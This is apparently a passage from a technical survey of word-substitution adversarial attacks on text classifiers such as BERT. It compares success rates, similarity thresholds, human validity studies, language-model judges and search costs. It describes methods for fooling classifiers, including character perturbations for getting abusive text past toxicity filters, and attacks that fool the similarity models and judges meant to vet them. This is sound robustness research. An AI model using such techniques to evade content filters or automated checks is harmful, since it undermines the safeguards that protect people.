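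Morris and colleagues also added LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker that relies mostly on hand-written rules, so that their new attack rejects any substitution that introduces an error the program can detect. LanguageTool had already found more errors in the changed text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some of these errors are rare in human writing, such as "a" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick". Across 3,115 examples from the two attacks, this error appeared 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the changed texts.

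### What happened to the success rate

The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, searches the same way as TextFooler but under the stricter limits. The table shows the results for BERT models on five datasets. Yelp contains business reviews, and MR contains one-sentence film reviews. The last three rows come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to see what it contributes.

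| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Mean meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Drop in percentage points | 71.1 | 87.9 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 80.3 |
| TFAdjusted without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
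| TFAdjusted without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

The altered texts also became harder to spot. Workers who saw a mix of original and altered reviews from MR correctly told them apart 69.2% of the time for TextFooler and 58.8% for TFAdjusted. Random guessing would give 50%.

The first row of success rates probably comes from a different program than the second. For all three review datasets, the TextFooler figure equals the rate implied by Jin and colleagues' published accuracies. On IMDB, for example, they reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, and (90.9 − 13.6)/90.9 is 85.0%. The same calculation gives 93.2% for Yelp and 86.6% for MR. Morris and colleagues ran TFAdjusted in TextAttack. In a later comparison of search methods, they also ran TextFooler's own settings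 there, and its success rate on MR was 91.1%. With that figure, the drop on MR would be 80.5 points instead of 76.0. The TFAdjusted paper also gives two success rates for TFAdjusted on MNLI, 14.8% in the main results and 14.3% in the ablation. These discrepancies are too small to undermine the finding.

The word threshold accounts for most of the drop in success rate. Removing it raises TFAdjusted's success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, even with the sentence threshold and grammar checker still in place. Removing the sentence threshold instead, while keeping the grammar checker and the word threshold of 0.9, raises the rate only to 22.9%. Removing the word threshold has the larger effect on every dataset. The grammar checker changes the rate by less than two percentage points when the two thresholds have already removed most candidates. The ablation does not show how much the checker would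 lower the success rate of the original TextFooler.

On IMDB, TFAdjusted without the word threshold succeeded on 87.1% of the reviews, slightly more than TextFooler, even though TextFooler's nominal thresholds are much lower. TFAdjusted's seemingly strict sentence threshold of 0.98 hardly hindered the attack on these reviews.

### Why a similarity of 0.98 means different things

One possible reason is length, since a single swap moves the similarity score less in a longer text. A simplified encoder shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that it adds up one vector of length 1 for each word, and that the vectors of different positions are at right angles to one another. If an attack replaces k of the n words with substitutes that each have a cosine of c with the original word, the similarity between the two texts is

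1 − k(1 − c)/n.

A sentence threshold of 0.98 then lets the attack change at most k = 0.02n/(1 − c) words, where n is the number of words in the text and c is the similarity between each substitute and the word it replaces. With substitutes at TextFooler's word-similarity threshold of 0.5, the attack could change eight words of a 215-word IMDB review but none in a 20-word MR review. With substitutes at 0.9, it could change 43 words of the IMDB review and four of the MR review. Raising the word threshold makes each substitute closer to the original word, but it also lets the attack change more words and still pass the sentence check.

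Real encoders are more complicated, and text length does not fully explain the ablation results. MNLI texts average only 11 words, yet the success rate without the word threshold was 82.7%. TextFooler's 15-word window reduces the dependence on length, but Morris encoded whole texts because both similarity models in that work were trained on complete inputs. A threshold calibrated with one method may not suit the other.

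A similarity threshold of 0.98 may not suit every encoder. Morris and colleagues give it as a threshold for the BERT sentence encoder in their paper, but in their description of the accompanying code they write that the survey established it for USE. One of the two accounts must be wrong, so anyone repeating the study has to check which encoder the released attack loads. Morris notes that BERTScore, a similarity measure that matches the words of two texts one by one, generally gives lower scores than USE, and suggests that a USE threshold of 0.8 might correspond to 0.5 on BERTScore. Someone who applies 0.98 to a new encoder without another survey has no evidence that readers would agree with it.

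### Does a low success rate mean the model is robust?

Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are "relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks" if the changes must preserve meaning and grammar. They add that their constraints may not be the best for every situation. The conclusion holds for the attack they ran but is weaker as a claim about the models, because an attack can also fail when its filters reject a substitution that readers would have accepted.

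In ten randomly chosen attempts on MR in the paper's appendix, TextFooler succeeded nine times and TFAdjusted once. TFAdjusted's strict limits correctly excluded several of TextFooler's texts, including one that changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and another that changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". The limits also made the attack fail on a review that calls a film "passable". TextFooler had flipped the label by replacing that word with "presentable", and many readers would probably judge the changed review the same way as the original.

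Choosing a threshold from average ratings is likely to exclude good substitutes. Suppose that half the word pairs in some range of cosines are rated 5 and the other half 2. Their average is 3.5, so a cutoff at an average of 4 removes all of them, including the half that readers consider perfect. The attack then cannot use those substitutes, even where they would expose a real error in the victim model.

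The published figures don't show how many usable examples were lost. On MR, TFAdjusted succeeded on 10.6% of inputs and TextFooler on 86.6%. If more than about 12% (10.6/86.6) of TextFooler's successful texts preserve the meaning, TextFooler found more meaning-preserving examples than TFAdjusted did. The corresponding share is 16% on IMDB and 6% on Yelp. To find out, one would need the share of individual texts with an average rating of at least 4, which can't be worked out from the mean ratings. TextFooler's mean of 3.37 on MR could come from texts that all scored about 3.4, none of which would meet the standard of 4, or from a mix of texts rated 5 and 2, almost half of which would meet it.

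TFAdjusted's successes also vary in quality. Their average meaning rating on Yelp is 3.94, just below the standard that Morris and colleagues set. Morris and colleagues collected no meaning ratings for SNLI and MNLI, so the drops of 87.3 and 80.3 points on those datasets rest on the assumption that thresholds from the surveys also suit sentence pairs. That assumption is riskier for sentence pairs than for reviews, because changing one detail can turn an entailment into a contradiction without making the sentence sound odd.

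TFAdjusted's 10.6% on MR can safely be taken to show only that this search, within these limits, found label-flipping texts for about one input in ten. A different search could find more, although the genetic algorithm Morris and colleagues tried under the same limits reached only 12.0%. The study gives much stronger evidence that TextFooler's original 86.6% is a poor measure of how often harmless rewording fools BERT, because the average reader was unsure whether those texts still had the same meaning.

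### When the attack fools the similarity model

Sentence encoders are neural networks too, and they make mistakes. Morris describes a sentence pair from SNLI in which the first sentence is about two bearded men sitting side by side, and the second reads "Two men are sitting down." The victim model correctly predicts that the second follows from the first. When the second sentence is changed to "Two women are standing down", the model correctly predicts a contradiction. USE nevertheless gives the original and changed versions a similarity of 0.93, so an attack with a threshold of 0.878 would count the new label as the victim model's error.

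In formal terms, an attack with victim model F, similarity model S and threshold ε counts a changed text x′ as a success if

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε.

Both conditions can hold when F is right and S is wrong. Morris calls a text that fools S a *second-order adversarial example*, regardless of what F predicts. A *first-order* example fools F, and S correctly accepts it. The success rate counts both kinds together.

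Morris ran two attacks at a range of thresholds to measure how easily a similarity model can be fooled. The first was an ordinary attack on a classifier that replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database, and used the similarity model as a filter. The second attacked the similarity model itself by replacing at least three words with antonyms from WordNet while trying to keep the similarity above the threshold ε. Three antonyms should normally change the meaning, so a good similarity model would give the result a low score.

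Plotting the success rate of the synonym attack against that of the antonym attack, with one point for each threshold, gives the *constraint robustness curve*. A useful similarity model lets many synonym attacks through before it lets through many antonym attacks, which puts more area under the curve. Morris divides this area by the product of the two attacks' highest success rates to get a score called ACCS, the Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic. If the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3 and the area is 0.105, then

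ACCS = 0.105/(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5.

The division puts scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the curve covers the whole range of thresholds for each model, two models can be compared without finding matching thresholds.

Morris compared USE with BERTScore on SNLI and two sets of film reviews, using three victim models for each dataset and 100 examples per attack. USE had the higher ACCS in all nine cases. On SNLI, USE scored between 0.678 and 0.730, and BERTScore between 0.569 and 0.590. The two were practically equal, at 0.383 and 0.382, when the victim was BERT on the MR film reviews. Morris considers neither model's scores especially high.

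Synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks at any given threshold. Morris infers from this that most published adversarial examples may be genuine errors by the victim model, but the experiment supports this only weakly. Nobody checked whether the synonym attack's successes preserved the meaning, so some of them may also be second-order examples. The antonym attack was also harder because it had to change at least three words, and its success rate would presumably be higher with a minimum of one. Two antonyms can cancel each other out, as when "I love good films" becomes "I hate bad films".

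Morris also cites the earlier surveys as showing that people found the meaning preserved "around 65% of the time". The survey paper reports a mean rating of 3.28 out of 5 for TextFooler, or 65.6% of the maximum. If Morris's figure comes from this rating, it is an average score, not the share of examples in which people found the meaning preserved.

A good and a bad change to the same sentence can have very similar scores. In one of Morris's examples, a reviewer says that a film may please those who love movies full of pop songs, but that young science fiction fans will leave in disgust. Replacing "however" with "still" and "disgust" with "horror" flips BERT's label and leaves a USE similarity of 0.96. Replacing "please", "love" and "young" with "displease", "hate" and "old" leaves a similarity of 0.92. TextFooler's effective threshold of 0.878 would accept both texts, and a USE threshold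 of 0.98 would reject both. Only a threshold between 0.92 and 0.96 would accept the first and reject the second, and another sentence may need a different threshold.

Morris found a similar result in a larger test, which took 1,000 sentences from SNLI and made ten versions of each by replacing between 10% and 50% of the words with either synonyms or antonyms. USE scored a randomly chosen synonym version higher than a randomly chosen antonym version only 63.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERTScore did so 71.0% of the time, although it was the worse filter in the attack experiments. Morris suggests that BERTScore may be better at judging changes of one or two words and USE at judging larger ones.

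## Whether successful examples keep their meaning

A flipped prediction is an error only if the original label is still correct for the changed text. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) points out that without this condition, attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial, because an attack could replace "amazing" with "awful".

F(x) is the model's prediction on a text x, and y(x) is the label that careful readers would give it. An attack on a correctly classified text x looks for a changed text x′ with F(x′) ≠ y(x), but the model makes an error on x′ only if F(x′) ≠ y(x′). The changed text is a valid example if y(x′) = y(x), in which case the two conditions are the same. If there are only two labels and the correct one has changed, every "successful" flip is a correct prediction. Some changed texts are so garbled that readers can't assign any label, so the model's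 prediction can't be right or wrong.

### A success rate that counts only valid examples

The validity-adjusted success rate corrects for this:

validity-adjusted success rate = attack success rate × share of successes judged valid.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two attacks each target 1,000 correctly classified texts, and readers check 100 randomly chosen successes from each.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
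|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 50% |
| Successes judged valid | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Validity-adjusted success rate | 0.90 × 0.40 = 36% | 0.50 × 0.80 = 40% |

Attack A has a much higher success rate, but B finds slightly more valid examples. B's lead is too small to trust with only 100 checked texts per attack. The 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points for A and 4 for B, and uncertainty in the success rates adds to both.

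Inputs with invalid examples need to stay in the denominator. Dropping the estimated 540 inputs where A's successes were invalid would leave 360 valid successes among 460 inputs, or 78% instead of 36%. Some researchers screen out bad texts before the analysis. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), 349 people rated whether altered statements followed realistically from a summary of the original. The researchers then dropped the 70 lowest-rated of the 293 alterations written by people, but none of those written by language models. Such screening is reasonable for studying plausible attacks, but it hides how often an attempt produces an implausible text.

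The adjusted rate covers only the examples an attack returns, so it can understate the model's weakness. Most attacks stop at the first example that changes the model's prediction. If that example is invalid, the input counts as a failed attack even if the search space also contains a valid one.

### Do readers still give the original label?

The most direct test is to show people the changed text alone and ask for its label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, did this with 378 adults, 200 of them recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. They ran nine attacks from TextAttack, with default settings, on sentiment classifiers for IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The texts had at most 50 words. Each participant labelled five changed and five unchanged texts, without knowing which were which, and said whether each seemed human-written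 or computer-altered. Later, participants saw changed texts beside their originals and rated from 1 to 4 whether the meaning was the same.

| Attack | Given the original label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved genetic attack | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
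| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Unchanged texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, while CLARE takes them from a language model. For the first four attacks in the table, the labels were about as accurate as for unchanged texts, with no statistically significant difference. For BAE and CLARE, the labels were barely more accurate than chance.

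Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers would put 28.14% of the changed texts in a different class. That overstates the damage from the attacks, because readers also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22% of the unchanged texts. The attacks account for the difference, about 17 percentage points. But this figure could also miss some damage, because participants had to choose between positive and negative, and those who couldn't tell would have guessed correctly about half the time.

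Xu and colleagues avoided this by adding "cannot tell" as an answer. They tested TextFooler and two white-box attacks, HotFlip and TYC, on an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens. To compare the attacks fairly, they tuned each until it lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to roughly the same level, about 90% in one setting and 70% in the other. Crowd workers who had passed a quiz then judged 50 texts per attack and setting, half of them originally positive and half negative. These are the answers for the stronger setting:

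| | Same sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged texts | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| TextFooler | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| HotFlip | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC | 33% | 33% | 34% |

TYC's poor result probably has to do with its use of ordinary GloVe vectors, which, unlike TextFooler's counter-fitted ones, don't keep antonyms apart.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment. The table supports this but gives mixed support to their claim that stronger attacks preserve sentiment less well. Between the weaker and stronger settings, the share of texts that kept their sentiment fell from 37% to 33% for TYC but rose from 44% to 57% for HotFlip. TextFooler could not be tuned to the weaker setting on this classifier.

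### Does each swap preserve the meaning?

A review can lose details and still be negative, so asking whether a change preserves meaning is stricter than asking whether it preserves the label. For *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers about single word swaps. They used TextAttack to run TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE on BERT classifiers for AG News and Yelp. For each attack, they showed five workers 100 swaps in a window of 11 words, with the changed word highlighted, and asked whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. Workers answered on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). For another 100 swaps per attack, ten workers saw only the two words.

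| Attack | Mean rating in context | Swaps rated above 5 in context | Swaps rated above 5 without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | 22% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | 21% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | 4% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | 0% |

A rating of 5 means "somewhat agree". BAE scored lowest even though its sentence-similarity threshold was the strictest of the four. In a trial run, many workers had agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentence. Hauser and colleagues added an instruction explaining the difference, along with test pairs to catch careless workers.

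To get from single swaps to whole texts, they defined an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid. If p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of swaps that workers accept, they estimate

share of valid attacks ≈ p(1)·q + p(2)·q² + p(3)·q³ + …

With TextFooler's q of 0.24, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps 5.8% and one with three 1.4%. This calculation gave estimates of about 4% valid attacks for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The headline claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning is an extrapolation, because no worker rated a complete changed text.

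The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. If good swaps instead clustered, so that 24% of texts contained only good ones and the rest only bad ones, 24% of the attacks would be valid however many words they changed. Hauser and colleagues expect their estimate to be too high, because readers may reject a text with several changes even if they would accept each change alone. They measured neither this effect nor clustering.

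The formula works especially poorly for labels. It predicts that validity falls steeply as an attack changes more words, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found no linear correlation between the number of changed words and how often readers gave the original label. Readers' ratings of how well the meaning was preserved did fall as more words changed.

Workers also accepted some swaps whose similarity was well below the thresholds that Morris and colleagues chose, which confirms that strict filters discard usable substitutes. Hauser and colleagues measured how much TextFooler gains from comparing each new text only with the previous version. When they made it compare each new text with the original instead, without changing the sentence similarity threshold, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

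### One attack, several questions

Jin and colleagues state in their abstract that TextFooler preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the class that people assign to it. Their human evaluation had two participants, according to an overview by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Whether the larger studies support the claim depends on the question being asked.

| Study | Question about TextFooler's output | Original shown? | Result |
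|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Is the text positive or negative? | No | 85.9% original label |
| Xu and colleagues | What is the sentiment? | No | 69% same sentiment |
| Xu and colleagues | Is it a good paraphrase? | Yes | 74% "yes" |
| Xu and colleagues | How natural is the text? | No | 74% "natural" |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Did a human write it, or did a computer alter it? | No | 38.5% "human" |
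| Hauser and colleagues | Does this swap preserve the fragment's meaning? | Yes, change highlighted | 24% of swaps above "somewhat agree" |

The wording does not explain all of the variation, because the studies also used different attack settings. Xu and colleagues limited TextFooler to between one and seven changed words and stopped at a moderate drop in accuracy, while Hauser and colleagues used attacks that succeeded on 85% to 90% of inputs. Comparisons within a study are safer. In the stronger setting of Xu and colleagues, raters judged HotFlip's texts to be bad paraphrases in 81% of answers but gave them the original sentiment in 57%. The same texts are therefore at most 19% valid when judged as paraphrases and 57% valid when judged by sentiment.

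How the texts are shown to people matters too. Hauser and colleagues argue that people comparing two long documents that differ in a few words will tend to call them similar because they won't check the details. Length may also affect suspicion. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers, and readers found synonym swaps hard to spot even after being told that someone had tampered with the paper. By contrast, the participants who suspected 60% of changed reviews had at most 50 words to inspect.

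Neither Xu and colleagues nor Hauser and colleagues report a measure of agreement between workers, so it is unclear how much their percentages would change with different workers.

### Where the bad substitutes come from

Human ratings show that many swaps fail, but they don't explain why. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) looked for the cause without human raters by checking substitutes against WordNet, which groups synonyms by sense. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and its synonym in that sense is "commend". "Urge" is a synonym only when "recommend" means to push for something. PWWS considers synonyms from every sense of a word, whichever sense the sentence uses.

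Chiang and Lee examined the 26,600 word swaps in 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News. Only 20.2% of the substitutes were synonyms for the original word as used in the sentence, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word. Another 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense, which usually made the sentence ungrammatical.

The other substitution sources contained even fewer synonyms. Of the 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors, an average of 0.22 were right-sense synonyms and 1.01 were wrong-sense ones. For BERT's predictions, the averages were 0.08 and 0.36 when the original word was masked, and 0.14 and 0.58 when it was left in the input. The paper mistakenly attributes the masked method to BERT-Attack and the unmasked one to BAE. Most of the remaining candidates were neither synonyms, antonyms nor other forms of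 the original word.

Similarity filters are meant to remove bad substitutes, so Chiang and Lee tested how well word-vector similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other substitutes. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, worse than guessing, because a form like "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than the synonym "commend" is. Sentence similarity did not help either, since replacing words with antonyms lowered it about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

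The results for TFAdjusted, the strict version of TextFooler, need qualifying because its high word-similarity threshold favours wrong verb forms, which its grammar checker, LanguageTool, often misses. Chiang and Lee deliberately introduced an average of 4.37 verb errors into each of 1,039 correct sentences, and LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97. They also observed that TFAdjusted often made this kind of swap. The resulting texts may keep their meaning and label but fail the requirement of correct grammar.

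WordNet is also a strict standard, because it doesn't list every acceptable substitute as a synonym. The program that Chiang and Lee used to identify each word's sense can make mistakes too. Even a synonym in the wrong sense may leave the label unchanged. "I highly urge it" is odd English, but most readers would still take it as praise. This may be why readers gave 74.8% of PWWS's changed reviews the original label in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, although only a fifth of its swaps on AG News were synonyms in the right sense.

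### Does an attacker need to hide the change?

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) object to applying all these standards to every attack. Someone who wants to post abuse past a filter needs the filter to miss it and readers to understand it, but it hardly matters whether readers notice the tampering. Researchers also use adversarial examples to test robustness to unusual inputs, explain a model's decisions and create training data, and Chen and colleagues argue that each purpose needs its own criteria. For security, they rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries above small changes and good writing.

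Their own attack, ROCKET, is deliberately crude. It inserts spaces and stray characters into words, deletes, swaps or replaces letters, and adds harmless words, such as "peace" repeated many times after an insult. They compared it with established attacks on ten datasets of security-related texts. For toxic comments and fake reviews, three annotators also rated 100 examples per attack and task from 0 (no harmful meaning left) to 2 (meaning fully preserved), and a vote decided each example's score. On toxic comments, ROCKET averaged 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35.

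Accounting for these scores changes the success rates considerably. On a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, BERT-Attack succeeded on 56.8% of inputs and ROCKET on 72.4%. BERT-Attack's average score of 0.35 means that at most 17.5% of its examples scored 2, while ROCKET's average means that at least 98% did. If the scores, which cover two toxic-text datasets, also hold for this one, the validity-adjusted rates are at most 10% for BERT-Attack and about 71% for ROCKET, which makes ROCKET far more useful to an abuser even though it makes no effort to hide its changes.

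This argument allows noticeable changes, but the label must still be correct. If a filter passes a message that is no longer abusive, it has made no mistake. Chen and colleagues therefore make preserving meaning a top priority, and note that their success rates are overestimates once validity is considered. Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise consider an attack failed if nobody perceives the hate speech as hateful. The two groups differ more on whether the text must avoid raising suspicion. Dyrmishi and colleagues point to phishing emails, which depend on the reader's trust and can fail if the wording is strange. Chen and colleagues agree that fluent spam and fake news work better, but would give up fluency when it conflicts with getting through the filter.

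For some tasks, readers can't verify the label. One of the fake-review datasets separates computer-generated reviews from presumably human ones. Swapping a few words doesn't change whether a person or a computer wrote the original review, and nobody can reliably tell which from the text alone. Annotators can only judge whether the altered review still works as a fake review.

### Language models as judges

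Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to ask language models whether a changed text is valid. *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared human and model judgments in a pilot study. TextFooler's success rate fell from 98.8% to 17.8% when only examples that people judged valid were counted, and to 20.0% when GPT-4 was the judge. For the faster genetic attack, the rate fell from 94.3% to 28.8% with human judges and 35.3% with GPT-4.

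GPT-4 was close to the human totals and somewhat more lenient. Similar totals don't prove that the judges accepted the same texts, though. Two judges could each accept 20 of 100 examples without agreeing on a single valid one. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance. The two judges above agree on 60 of the 100 examples, all rejections, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.60. Each judge accepts 20% of the examples and rejects 80%, so by chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of them. This gives a κ of −0.25.

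*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports kappa values for individual judgments of whether 150 altered prompts kept their meaning. The judges were two people and a model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The model agreed with each person (kappa 0.680 and 0.639) about as well as the two people agreed with each other (0.634). This is encouraging, but the prompts were inputs to chatbots, so the result may not carry over to word swaps in attacks on text classifiers.

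High agreement among people doesn't validate a model's ratings. In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, GPT-4o's average ratings for meaning preservation range from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5 across 36 ways of rewriting a text. Three annotators checked 300 pairs, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.71. The paper takes this as confirmation that at least 92% of the rewrites remained fluent and on topic. But kappa measures only how much the annotators agreed with one another, not how many texts they accepted or whether GPT-4o would have accepted the same ones. Staying on topic is also a weaker requirement than keeping the label, since a positive and a negative review can be about the same film.

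A judge's mistakes matter most when few examples are valid. Let v be the true share of valid examples, s the share of valid ones that the judge accepts and f the share of invalid ones that it wrongly accepts. The judge then accepts a share

a = v·s + (1 − v)·f.

Suppose that v is 20%, s is 90% and f is 15% (again invented numbers). The judge accepts 0.18 + 0.12 = 30% of the examples, half as many again as are really valid. Researchers who have people check a random sample can estimate s and f and then solve for v:

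v = (a − f)/(s − f) = (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) = 20%.

The check should cover each attack separately, because one attack may produce mistakes that the judge misses more often than another's.

The search should also not use the judge's verdicts. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a word-substitution attack whose search favours high sentence-encoder similarity, few changed words, no new LanguageTool errors and fluent text. Good scores on those measures are weak evidence of quality because the attack optimises them directly, so it helps that Guo and colleagues also have a language model assess the results. If a later attack used that model's verdicts to choose substitutes, its search could find texts that fool both the judge and the victim model, as already happens with sentence encoders.

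## Search method, word importance and query budget

Two attacks with the same substitutes and constraints have the same search space, but their success rates can still differ because each attack usually tries only a tiny part of that space. The search method determines which part the attack tries and how many queries it needs. Yoo and colleagues say most earlier papers did not consider the number of queries.

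### Five search methods and what they cost

Yoo and colleagues compared five search methods in TextAttack. All five favor candidate texts that lower the victim model's confidence in the correct label, and none may change the same word twice. Below, W is the number of words in the text and T is the largest number of substitutes for any word.

*Full greedy search* tries every substitute in every position, keeps the single best change and starts again from the new text. The first round takes up to W·T queries, the second up to (W − 1)·T, and so on, for a total of

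T·(W + (W − 1) + … + 1) = T·W(W + 1)/2.

The cost therefore grows with the square of the text's length.

*Greedy search with word importance ranking*, which TextFooler uses, ranks the words first and then visits each position once in that order. For a text of W words with up to T substitutes each, ranking by deletion takes W queries and trying the substitutes takes up to W·T, so doubling the length of the text only about doubles the number of queries.

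*Beam search* works like full greedy search but keeps the best b texts after each round. With b = 1 the two are identical. With a larger b, the search can still succeed when the first change that looks best does not lead to a successful attack.

The 2018 attack uses a *genetic algorithm* that maintains a population of p altered texts for up to g generations. In each generation, it tries the substitutes for one randomly chosen word in each text.

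*Particle swarm optimisation* also keeps a population of candidate texts. For each text, it scores all one-word changes and picks one at random, with a higher probability for changes that help the attack more. It also mixes in words from the best version of that text so far and from the best text in the population.

The last column of the table applies these rules to the film review from the beginning. Eight of its twelve words can be changed, and each of those has 50 substitutes. As in the benchmark, each population has 60 texts and the search runs for 20 generations.

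| Search method | Growth in queries | Approximate ceiling for the film review |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with deletion ranking | W·T | 412 |
| Full greedy | W²·T | 1,800 |
| Beam search, b = 4 | b·W²·T | 6,000 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | b·W²·T | 11,600 |
| Genetic algorithm | g·p·T | 60,000 |
| Particle swarm | g·p·W·T | 480,000 |

Attacks seldom get near these ceilings, because they stop at the first success and the constraints remove many substitutes.

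### Which word to change first

Greedy search with ranking needs a rule for ordering the words. Yoo and colleagues tested four rules and a random order.

| Rule | Importance of a word | Queries before the first substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown token | Change in score when a marker for an unknown word replaces it | W |
| Deletion | Change in score when the attack deletes it | W |
| PWWS | Unknown-token change multiplied by the largest gain from any allowed substitute | About W + W·T |
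| Gradient | Size of the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the word | None, but needs access to the model's internals |
| Random | None | None |

The first two rules measure how much the victim model relies on a word, not how much an attack can gain by changing it. Suppose that hiding "contrived" lowers the correct label's score by 0.40, but its best substitute lowers the score by 0.02. Hiding "totally" lowers the score by 0.10, and its best substitute lowers it by 0.20. Unknown-token ranking starts with "contrived". PWWS compares 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008 with 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 and starts with "totally". To compute these products, PWWS has to try every substitute for every word before it changes anything, which takes as many queries as the first round of full greedy search, plus W queries for the markers.

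TextFooler's paper and its released code seem to differ on whether to delete words or mask them. The choice probably matters little, since the two rules' success rates are within 1.6 percentage points of each other in every setting of the benchmark.

A discrepancy between the benchmark's description of the ranked search and its pseudocode could matter more. Yoo and colleagues write that the search continues until it succeeds or has gone through all the words, but their pseudocode, read literally, ends it at the first word with no allowed substitute. A program that followed the pseudocode would give up early on many texts, and its success rate would depend heavily on the ranking.

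### Exchanging the search methods of two attacks

Morris and colleagues tested whether TextFooler outperformed the 2018 genetic attack because of its search method or its constraints. They ran both search methods under TextFooler's constraints and again under the stricter constraints of TFAdjusted, attacking BERT on 1,000 MR reviews.

| Constraints | Search method | Success rate | Average queries | Words changed |
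|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Ranked greedy | 91.1% | 77.0 | 18.9% |
| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,225.7 | 17.2% |
| TFAdjusted | Ranked greedy | 10.6% | 27.1 | 11.1% |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,431.6 | 11.0% |

The genetic algorithm outperformed TextFooler's search under both loose and strict constraints, reversing the apparent ranking in the original papers. However, it needed 42 times as many queries under the loose constraints and 164 times as many under the strict ones. An attacker who pays for each query would probably still prefer TextFooler's search.

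Changing the search method moved the success rate by at most 3.9 points, while changing the constraints moved it by more than 80. The genetic algorithm's 1.4-point lead under the strict constraints may be due to chance. If the two runs had used separate samples of 1,000 reviews, the margin of error for the difference would be about 2.8 points. Both searches attacked the same reviews, so comparing them review by review would be more precise, but that requires the results for individual reviews.

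### Fifteen settings with a common search space

Yoo and colleagues applied the same principle to many more searches. They used three search spaces, each with a rule that the new word must have the same part of speech as the old one:

- neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, with a word cosine and a BERTScore of at least 0.9;
- substitutes from HowNet, a database that describes words by their smallest units of meaning, with a BERTScore of at least 0.9;
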